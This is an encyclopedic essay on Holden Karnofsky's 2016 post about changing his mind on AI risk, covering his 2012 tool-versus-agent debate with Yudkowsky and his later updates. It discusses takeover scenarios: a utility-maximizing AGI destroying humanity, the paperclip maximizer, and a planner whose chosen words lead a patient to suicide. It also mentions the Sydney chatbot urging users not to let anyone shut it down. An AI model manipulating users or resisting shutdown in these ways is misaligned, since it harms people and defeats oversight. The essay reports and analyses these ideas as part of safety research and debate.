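# Holden Karnofsky's "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About" (2016)

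## Karnofsky's 2012 case against the Singularity Institute

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* is a short blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. He published it on 6 September 2016 as a summary of a much longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The three issues are the importance of risks from advanced artificial intelligence, the value of the effective altruism community (people who use reasoning to try to do as much good as possible), and how far to trust ideas and projects that lack feedback loops. A feedback loop is the chance to repeatedly try something, see how it goes and adjust.

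Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to publish something so personal. It deliberately gave individual leaders and programme officers great weight in choosing causes and grants, so a change in Karnofsky's beliefs could change where the money went. He compared this to hedge funds and venture capital firms, where a change in the leaders' worldview can matter a great deal for investment strategy.

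Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that were proven, cost-effective and able to grow. In 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, a branch free to consider any kind of giving. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of it. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity associated with the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its central concern was the value alignment problem, which is how to give a powerful AI system objectives that match human values. In 2012 the institute called a system with such objectives "Friendly".

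People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. Karnofsky first answered briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), saying that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. On 11 May 2012, he explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted the essay only on Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality, because he thought everyone who would care would see it there.

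### Two objections to Friendliness theory

Karnofsky began by restating the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores each possible state of the world, and it will reshape the world to get the highest score it can. Humans will be unable to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what a utility function could score highly, so unless someone designs the function with great care, the AGI will in effect wipe humanity out. So someone must work out a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI runs.

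Karnofsky's first objection was that the probability of a catastrophic outcome would exceed 90% even if the institute built its AGI, had a formal argument that the utility function was Friendly, and got 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. He cited a comparison to cryptography by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter. After decades of work on security proofs, researchers still find errors in the proofs or in the formal definitions of "secure" they rely on. Karnofsky added that the programmers might formalise their values correctly, but the values themselves could turn out to be disastrous. Or the utility function might be sound but the machine's model of the world flawed, and nobody might notice until the machine had already changed a great deal. He worried most about carrying out such a complex plan without first testing it by experiment.

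Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, and Yudkowsky challenged it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Yudkowsky wrote that human values are complicated but finitely so, and asked what Karnofsky knew in advance that all those careful people would miss. He also denied that anyone was treating a proof as a guarantee, since most of the safety would have to come from proving the right thing. The 90% figure does look too precise for the intuition behind it. Still, the objection shows that Karnofsky in 2012 was more pessimistic than the institute about making a powerful AI agent safe.

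His remaining theoretical objection, the third in his numbering, was that the scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence, which he thought unlikely. He argued that specialised programs already outdid humans in a growing number of domains. Such programs might change the world, or improve our ability to study AI, so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless by the time it mattered. In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute, he had compared its work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, also record the doubts of Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later headed the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thought the concepts "friendly" and "unfriendly" would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened.

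Karnofsky also argued that friendliness may come with capability if "intelligent" in practice means "does what seems good to the programmer". Programmers judged the question-answering system Watson, for example, by whether its answers matched those of a well-informed human, and Siri by whether it helped people. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

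In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, argued that Karnofsky had misunderstood what a Friendly AI team would do. The team would build expertise, including about which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than blindly pursue one approach. Karnofsky accepted that a broader mission weakened his criticism, but he thought donors would find it harder to hold the group to its results than if it had a narrow task. A group that promised to work on whatever reduced the risk was asking donors to trust its general excellence, and he wanted much stronger evidence before doing so.

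### Tools and agents

Karnofsky cared most about the second objection. He later wrote in the long 2016 document that he had come to suspect it also explained why computer science experts ignored the institute.

Karnofsky began with the example of Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program only displays the result of a calculation, and nothing in its code rewards getting anyone to follow the route, so nothing would lead it to deceive the user. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which does the same calculation and then acts on the result.

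| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the data D | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user A, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

Wherever programmers can separate step 1 from step 2, they can write the tool's second step instead of the agent's. Karnofsky believed this was possible for most or all existing software, and he saw no reason AGI should be different. The institute's writers had discussed question-answering AIs, which they called oracles, but mostly as agents with goals, which humans had to keep confined. A tool in Karnofsky's sense had no goals. It could also help people study Friendliness by letting them inspect the predicted results of a utility function before anyone gave that function to an agent.

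He had written the idea as a short program in an email to Tallinn on 18 May 2011. The program is shown below in slightly simplified notation.

1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`. The program takes the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule. Karnofsky thought a human-level grasp of what the speaker wants would be enough.
2. `foreach action in all_possible_actions`. The program goes through a fixed list of actions one at a time.
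3. `action_outcome = prediction_function(action, data)`. For each action it predicts what would happen, using a fixed body of data larger than any human could process.
4. `utility = utility_function(action_outcome)`. It scores the predicted outcome by the rule from the first line.
5. `if (utility > leading_utility)`. When a score beats the best so far, the program stores that score and that action as the new leaders.
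6. `report(leading_action)`. After the last action it displays the winner, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

No line carries out the action. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, adding that only the third line needed abilities beyond those of existing humans and computers. Tallinn named that line. He argued that a predictor that strong is one small step from an agent, because someone only has to write a "master" program that keeps asking it for the best next move and then makes the move. His example was a program that repeatedly asks which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a program was probably, though not definitely, trivial. He already thought the tool "enormously dangerous", but chiefly because a greedy or malicious owner could use it to take over the world.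 He did not expect such an owner to consult research on Friendliness.

This exchange shows the proposal's weak point. If the two steps are so easy to separate that anyone can build a tool, anyone who has the tool can add the missing step.

In the 2012 essay Karnofsky also addressed three other replies. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program must be an agent. He answered that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool, and that software able to improve itself this way would probably already be a powerful tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend gathering more, which leaves the decision to people. The third was that competitors would race to build agents to gain power. He answered that anyone reckless enough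 to do that would be unlikely to slow down to apply Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security against such people. That may be the right remedy, but the danger from agents remains, however good the tools are.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2012. He argued that the difficulties appear when somebody tries to turn the English sentence "just make suggestions" into mathematics. He did not say that a tool was impossible or a bad idea.

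Yudkowsky first criticized the second line of the program. Google Maps does not check every route, and no planner could check every possible action in the world. A planner has to search selectively and settle for a good answer, and the answer it finds depends on the search method as well as the scoring rule. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution exactly, but mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and 15 more to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that could outdo humans at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, rather than just go through a list of possible actions.

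The last line, `report`, raises a problem that is at least as hard. The true explanation of a chess program's pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner explains why a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, humans may be unable to check the explanation. Adding understandability to the scoring rule would make the program choose its words for their effect on a person's beliefs. Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and by the program's criteria the disease is gone at no cost. If the rule rewards good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, a useful falsehood can score better than the truth. Under either rule, the program affects the world through its reader, even though it has no step for acting on the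 world directly.

Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the normal form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking anyone's permission, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that advises them because they see it. He concluded that choosing between tools and agents was itself work for AI safety specialists, who would need much the same skills whichever design was chosen.

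Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more formal proposal. He suggested running an efficient approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, as a tool. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate further only after many successful rounds. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not do this, because it predicts only its own future sensory input, its internal models need not correspond to anything a human would recognise, and its plans are only output signals. He added that "what will be its effect?" is not a simple question, because every action has countless effects and a program must already have a model of what people care about to pick out those worth mentioning.

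Karnofsky argued that ordinary software developers kept solving these problems, though he did not claim they were trivial. He could not make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but the route map showed him what he needed. Developers build something, look at it through an interface and improve it without first proving it safe, and he questioned why AGI should reverse this. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms and offered little explanation for its recommendations. He called the appeal to Google Maps "reference class tennis", because everyone has a favourite analogy and nobody can settle which one counts. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team did have good interfaces for understanding its system, and the two did not pursue the point further.

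Yudkowsky's argument about the program itself was stronger, since much of the difficulty turned out to be in the lines Karnofsky treated as routine. Karnofsky's preference for trial over advance proof held up better, because Yudkowsky never showed that a theory worked out before any system exists would be safer than cautious experiments with tools. By 2016 Karnofsky gave the distinction between tools and agents less weight, partly because of the rise of deep learning and reinforcement learning.

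### The organisation

The institute could not point to a record of repeating something that worked, so Karnofsky thought he had to judge its people. He found few impressive endorsements. Supporters named the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no statement from either backing the institute's specific views, and he had the impression that both disagreed with those views. He also thought the institute resisted tests of its ability. It could have tried to produce useful, harmless innovations, preferably ones that sold, but it had not. Tallinn had objected to this demand in 2011, arguing that someone looking for a cure for a terminal disease should not have to show that the cure has commercial by-products.

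Many of the institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no good evidence for this. He suspected that this belief led them to explain away disagreement as other people's poor reasoning. He also thought they spent too much time on blog posts and rationality training and too little on AI theory.

Karnofsky also criticised the institute over the theft of $118,803, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. He dated the theft to 2009, while Muehlhauser dated it to 2010. Karnofsky thought it showed a major failure of hiring or of financial controls, and he had found no satisfactory public account of it. According to a comment under Muehlhauser's reply, the board reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so.

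Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed with much of this. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. In a comment on the essay, he listed what had changed since September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and several people watching the bank accounts. He wrote that many of these steps came straight from a beginner's handbook for nonprofits, and that lack of money had not prevented the institute from taking them earlier. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour.

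### "Even a chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success made the institute the best place to give. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for an argument in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff determines what you should do.

In the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post, Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He considered it Pascal's Mugging when someone multiplied an enormous benefit by a probability he had no sense of, except that it seemed very low. Nick Beckstead, who later reviewed the draft of the 2012 essay, replied that one can often set a lower bound on a vague probability. He argued that voting in a swing state is not a mugging, even though one vote may have only a one-in-ten-million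 chance of deciding a presidential election. By the same reasoning, a one-in-ten-million chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by 1% should be worth paying for. That amounts to a reduction of one in a billion, which Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve.

Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably set any minimum on the institute's chance of success. This holds only if the case for the institute is as weak as he thought, so the dispute depends on his other objections. Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, also rejected the argument from tiny chances, so on this point Karnofsky disagreed more with the institute's donors than with its leaders.

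### What could change his mind

Although he criticised the institute, Karnofsky called the reduction of global catastrophic risks a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund for later use. He promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of replies, provided that the institute's executive director or a majority of its board authorised them for publication. He made no such promise about ordinary comments. More impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his view of the institute, and clear statements from Thiel and Kurzweil in support of Friendliness theory would shift it somewhat. If he came to see the institute as an outstanding opportunity, he would probably try to raise money for it. Muehlhauser submitted three texts as authorised replies, totalling 13,940 words: his own long response, his list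 of reforms and Yudkowsky's essay on tools.

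## First change: the importance of risks from advanced AI

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007. For years, he gave the most weight to the fact that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. In the long 2016 document, he says he had assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely some community is to have deep knowledge of it and the credentials to prove it. Computer scientists seemed to be that community for AI risk, and they did not endorse the Singularity Institute, so he inferred that they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. He felt unqualified to judge the ideas himself, and when people called them "wacky" or "silly," he took that as further evidence against them.

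Karnofsky's best guess at the missing counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents, partly because his technical friends outside the institute's circle often found the idea of tool AI intuitive.

### What changed between 2013 and 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They described colleagues who had little interest in the institute's topics, or who avoided them for fear of looking unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. His 2012 reasoning had left out the possibility that experts may be silent because they have never looked at the question.

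In January 2014 his team began a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief look at a possible cause. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists three senior computer scientists the team spoke to between February and April: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State.

The team disagreed about what it was finding. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger wrote that most academic AI researchers seemed not to see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. He was inclined to defer to them. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that supported this lack of concern, and he thought one would be worth funding even if it proved them right. Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause considerably more promising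 than Berger did. He guessed that researchers were inactive "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now", and that they had no justified confidence that action could wait.

The same note said that the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". This sounds like the "even a chance" argument Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, but it differs in degree. He had objected to tiny probabilities that nobody could estimate, and by 2014 he no longer thought the probability was tiny.

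In *Superintelligence*, published later in 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. In one of his simplified examples, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. It does harm because it pursues exactly the goal it has, even though it understands people perfectly well.

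Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very close to what MIRI had been saying for years, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, including from public figures. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This last report was the most direct evidence against his old theory, because researchers could not have been withholding a considered rebuttal to points they had never encountered.

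The critics did not impress Karnofsky either. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the write-up of the shallow investigation, treated *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 discussion on Edge.org, as broadly representative of the arguments against worrying. In that discussion, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion that in practice serves an elite. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) replied that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book. GiveWell sided with Russell, who thought that many critics were discussing conscious machines driven by negative emotions, when the worry was about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective.

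The Edge discussion is a poor sample of expert opinion, however, because few of its 18 listed respondents were AI researchers. Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks took part, but so did the geneticist George Church, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Lee Smolin. Weak arguments from this group are little evidence of what a machine learning researcher might have said after a month's thought. GiveWell had better evidence from also approaching senior computer scientists directly.

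The team paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was planning a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for the team in early 2015. After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" in its review of global catastrophic risks that year.

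Karnofsky concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, could count at the time as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. The subject mixes technical and social questions, and it doesn't match any recognisable near-term problem or belong to any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

### How much the evidence should have moved him

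Karnofsky could learn more from the reaction to the book than from the years of silence before it, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative, and he gave none himself. Suppose he began 70% confident that experts had a strong hidden rebuttal, and a famous book then put the argument in front of them. The chance that no public rebuttal looks good to him might be 20% if the experts have a strong one and 80% if they don't. The remaining 20% in the second case allows for a bad argument fooling him.

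| | A hidden rebuttal exists | No rebuttal exists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that no good rebuttal appears | 20% | 80% |
| Product | 14% | 24% |

No good rebuttal appears. The probability that one exists is now 14 / (14 + 24), or about 37%.

Before the book, experts who had a rebuttal had little reason to answer a small charity's blog posts, and those who had never considered the matter had nothing to publish. If both kinds of expert would stay silent 90% of the time, the products are 63% and 27%, and the probability stays at 70%. Silence changes the estimate only if one kind of expert is more likely to be silent than the other. In 2012 Karnofsky treated experts' silence as if it had confirmed his starting assumption about them.

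The weak point in the later update is that Karnofsky judged the critics' arguments himself, after years of calling himself unqualified to judge MIRI's. A layman may fail to recognise a good rebuttal. If that possibility raises the 20% in the table to 50%, the estimate falls only to about 59%, and a hidden rebuttal is still more likely than not.

The conference has a different problem, which is that people who travel to a meeting on AI safety tend to take the subject seriously already, and a researcher with a decisive objection might well have stayed at home. Karnofsky wrote in the 2016 document that he did not rely on the participants' support, and he thought the open letter was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of *Superintelligence*. He relied instead on the fact that, from everything he knew, including reports from the conference, no strong counterargument had turned up. This answers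 only part of the worry, because a self-selected meeting is also a bad place to look for counterarguments. An independent test as strong as the book's reception would have cut the 37% to about 13%, but the conference justifies a smaller cut.

GiveWell made an odder use of the open letter, counting it as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, their support was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without examining the question, so people well placed to look into the risk were failing to do so. GiveWell applied this second reading only to people who had signed without comments or disclaimers beyond those it had already seen, so a signatory's public explanation for rejecting the worry could have counted against it. The reasoning is fair as long as such explanations really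 would have lowered GiveWell's concern.

Even a perfect search for rebuttals could have shown only that experts had no ready answer, not that Bostrom was right. In 2016, Karnofsky accordingly claimed only that the value alignment problem was a real risk and that he had misread the experts' lack of interest.

He also needed a view of how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he put very little trust in expert surveys. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered Vincent Müller and Bostrom's survey of leading AI researchers the most useful. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines that can do most human jobs by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean answer). That agreed with his own view, but he thought they were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob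 Steinhardt. They were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, all fairly junior, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them was risky.

Between 2012 and 2016, Karnofsky went from deferring to experts whose reasons he had never heard to putting more weight on a few who had explained theirs to him at length. This is an improvement if those advisers reasoned well, but it also makes his view depend heavily on whom he happened to know.

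### The conditions he set in 2012

In 2012 Karnofsky said that authorised replies, impressive achievements or strong endorsements might change his mind about the Singularity Institute. Russell's agreement comes closest to meeting one of these conditions, but he agreed that the problem was important and did not endorse the organisation. Karnofsky had also asked for statements from Thiel and Kurzweil, but they play no part in his account of what changed. He listed improvements in MIRI's operations, especially its focus, among the lesser reasons.

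The mismatch is understandable, because his conditions were about whether to fund one charity, while he changed his mind about the importance of a problem. Still, his whole position in 2012 assumed that AI researchers had a good answer to the argument, and he didn't say what it would mean if they read it and had none. Testing that assumption would have been more useful than hearing from Peter Thiel.

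After this change, Karnofsky would spend more time investigating "wacky" ideas that might be very important, though he still refused to bet on one without investigating it thoroughly. He would also need less evidence to conclude that such an idea was unpopular because nobody had engaged with it.

### Tools and agents after 2012

Karnofsky gave three reasons in 2016 for putting less weight on the tool-agent argument. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward signal which ones work. A program trained this way acts from the start, so an effective agent may be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Another was deep learning, which stores what a system has learned in a very large set of numbers that people cannot easily read. The tool he had in mind had to show its user why it preferred one option to another, and he had assumed that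 programmers could generally arrange this. He knew in 2012 that agents might be easier to build than tools and that tools might not be able to explain their choices, but he thought both unlikely.

Karnofsky's remaining reason was that he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his against *Superintelligence*. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because some researchers came close. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared the fear to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations, in remarks quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Brooks published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) on the site Robohub. A commenter in the Less Wrong thread *So should intelligence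 and autonomy be equated?* connected Etzioni's objection with AGI "in tool mode" and said it "does keep coming up". Neither Etzioni nor Brooks proposed Karnofsky's design, but the intuition behind it was evidently common among researchers, as Karnofsky had supposed in 2012.

Karnofsky wrote that the tool approach still had potential, but that he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. GiveWell kept a version of the idea in 2015, when it listed as a real uncertainty whether advanced AI tools would arrive before advanced agents and change the situation for anyone preparing for the agents.

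For a few years that is roughly what happened. The chatbots of the early 2020s answered questions on almost any subject and mostly left people to act on the answers. In April 2023 Ben West asked on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's discussion site, who had turned out to be right (West 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*). JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong. He said a single system was useful for many more things than the tool camp would have predicted, but he was surprised that it was "extremely non-agentic". Evaluators, he noted, had to coax GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, into behaviour that needed only rudimentary agency. Another commenter, Habryka, disagreed, arguing that the models imitate humans, who are agents. He mentioned Sydney, a chatbot that had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down.

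Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI development was already clearly heading by default towards the kind of agents MIRI had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would count himself very wrong if the best systems in five years were still "basically autocomplete" and could not take long series of actions without a human. West's post also quoted the writer Gwern, who had argued that agents would beat tools because they would be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money. One participant in the Less Wrong version of the debate, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, since people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

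Gwern and Kokotajlo were right about the direction AI would take. By late 2026 the leading models worked as agents and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karnofsky was therefore right to revise his 2012 view that tools "ought to be our default picture" of AGI. The details fit his revision less well, because the first widely capable systems learned mainly by imitating human text, and developers turned them into agents afterwards. Jaan Tallinn had warned Karnofsky in 2011 that this step would be small. A commenter in West's thread observed that internet users had quickly begun turning models into agents without waiting for the AI companies.

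In the Less Wrong thread, the commenter also raised a difficulty for MIRI's side. Nate Soares of MIRI had used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, to show how hard it is to give a machine even a simple goal. The commenter noted that GPT-4 usually interpreted instructions sensibly and did not go to such extremes. If the story were basically right, a system that capable should already have been failing by taking instructions too literally. He did not think this removed the danger, since a system can understand perfectly what people want and still seek power or deceive them. But it counts in favour of Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that some friendliness might come with capability.

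Tool AI still has support as a proposal about what people should build. A May 2023 discussion, linked beneath Karnofsky's 2012 essay, covers deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's argument for tool AI and for a ban on "executive AI". A ban makes sense only if programmers would otherwise build agents. Bengio thus shares Karnofsky's judgement that tools are safer, but not his forecast that they would be the default.

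### Funding and expert opinion

The events that persuaded Karnofsky also made him wonder whether the field still needed his money. In 2015 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, but Musk's gift had just added $10 million to the field. Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks that year and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

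Open Philanthropy then examined the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals and decided to help fund the grants. The call covered technical questions, such as how to prove that a system meets its specification and how to keep control of it once it is running, as well as questions of law, economics and policy. Open Philanthropy also hired Daniel Dewey on contract to survey the whole field.

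Over the same year Karnofsky changed his mind about timing, and came to think there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote that without this estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area but not such a high priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, published in 2016, he announced a larger "bet" on AI than on any other focus area that year. He measured the bet in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and was not sure he would find any very large grants to make.

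AI researchers were still arguing publicly about the danger when Karnofsky published his change of mind. In the autumn of 2016, Etzioni cited a survey of researchers to argue that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that many prominent experts had recognised the possibility. They said the danger came from running an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described this problem in 1960, and nobody had solved it.

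More researchers have since publicly supported such concerns. The Future of Life Institute lists AI researchers among the supporters of its later *Statement on Superintelligence*, along with faith leaders, business pioneers and national security staff. Such a statement attracts people who agree with it, so the list shows that some experts are concerned, but not how common that concern is.

Some members of the effective altruism community think the movement has read the experts selectively. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* predicts that many will come to regret the movement's shift towards AGI, and will wonder why they "trusted a minority of experts over the majority". In 2016, Karnofsky would have answered that the majority had not studied the question. That was a reasonable description of the field he met in 2013. It becomes harder to defend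 as more researchers study the question and some of them remain unworried, because lack of attention no longer explains their disagreement.

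## Second change: the effective altruism community

Karnofsky changed his mind about one group within what became the effective altruism community. He began meeting them in 2007, mostly in New York, and associated them with the rationality blog *Overcoming Bias* and later with Less Wrong. The group included Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. In the long 2016 document he calls them "pre-effective-altruists", because the term "effective altruism" was not yet in use and altruism did not seem to him to be their main interest. He does not count people he first met as donors to GiveWell's charities, or others such as the philosopher Peter Singer, as part of this group.

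Karnofsky enjoyed their company. They tried to spell out why they believed things, wrote at length about their own thinking and cared more about intense debate than politeness. But he strongly doubted that he should change his priorities because of them. They had few impressive accomplishments, and in his experience they were worse at running organisations than most people who do so. Their plans were also enormous. Staff at the Singularity Institute thought they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

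Karnofsky also distrusted the way effective altruists argued from simple premises to startling conclusions with little investigation. His example was a philosophy essay of about five pages.

### *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if a life lasts about a century, each second of delay in colonising the supercluster means more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

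Although this seems to give utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total wellbeing, a reason to speed up technology, Bostrom argues that safety matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the probability that humanity colonises space by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, the same as avoiding a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He concludes that for utilitarians the maxim "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

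When Karnofsky tried arguments like this on his friends, they generally found them crazy but hard to refute. He did not know whether there were any realistic threats of human extinction, or whether governments were already doing whatever could be done about them. Bostrom's calculation compares safety with speed, so it doesn't help with either question or with a donor's choice between projects.

Bostrom recognises the need for that comparison in one case. Some utilitarians care only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If they also expect nobody alive today to benefit from colonising space, he says they need to calculate in detail where they can contribute most. Karnofsky's complaint was in effect that everybody needs to do this.

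Karnofsky met with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in January 2014, in a conversation recorded in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). He complained that people kept telling him existential risk was clearly the most important cause, and citing an essay that didn't address whether the cause was neglected. Yudkowsky replied, "I endorse your objection." He then checked the essay and found nothing wrong in it, but wished it had included a caveat that charities focused on existential risk are not necessarily the best way to reduce it. Part of the disagreement was over the definition of "existential risk," which Karnofsky had taken to mean sudden extinction, while the other two included anything that left humanity far short of its potential.

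Karnofsky's contacts had long explained his resistance more simply, as reliance on an "absurdity heuristic", which means rejecting an argument because its conclusion feels wacky. He admitted that this may have been a factor, even a major one, but he had watched for it, and his conscious reasoning was different. He took their strange conclusions, thin arguments and little practical success together as a sign that they lacked the mental habits of people who get things done, and would therefore miss subtle objections that such habits would catch. He even worried that he liked their arguments only because they talked the way he did.

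Karnofsky's change of mind fits both explanations, because between 2013 and 2015 AI risk became more respectable while he was also learning how much work its proponents had done. One could in principle tell the explanations apart, since a person who follows the absurdity heuristic should become more open to a conclusion when it becomes respectable, while a person who reasons as Karnofsky described should do so when he finds deeper investigation or better results behind it.

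### Why he came to trust them more

AI risk was the biggest single reason Karnofsky changed his mind about the community. He had seen its focus on AI risk as a strange obsession and now saw it as an early insight, though he still called the case far from settled.

From 2013 to 2015, Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas by asking how important a problem was, how neglected it was, and how much difference extra work could make. Most of the causes that excited the effective altruism community did very well on these criteria, particularly farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. Karnofsky concluded that the community's excitement was a better guide than he had thought to which causes he would find promising after investigating them himself.

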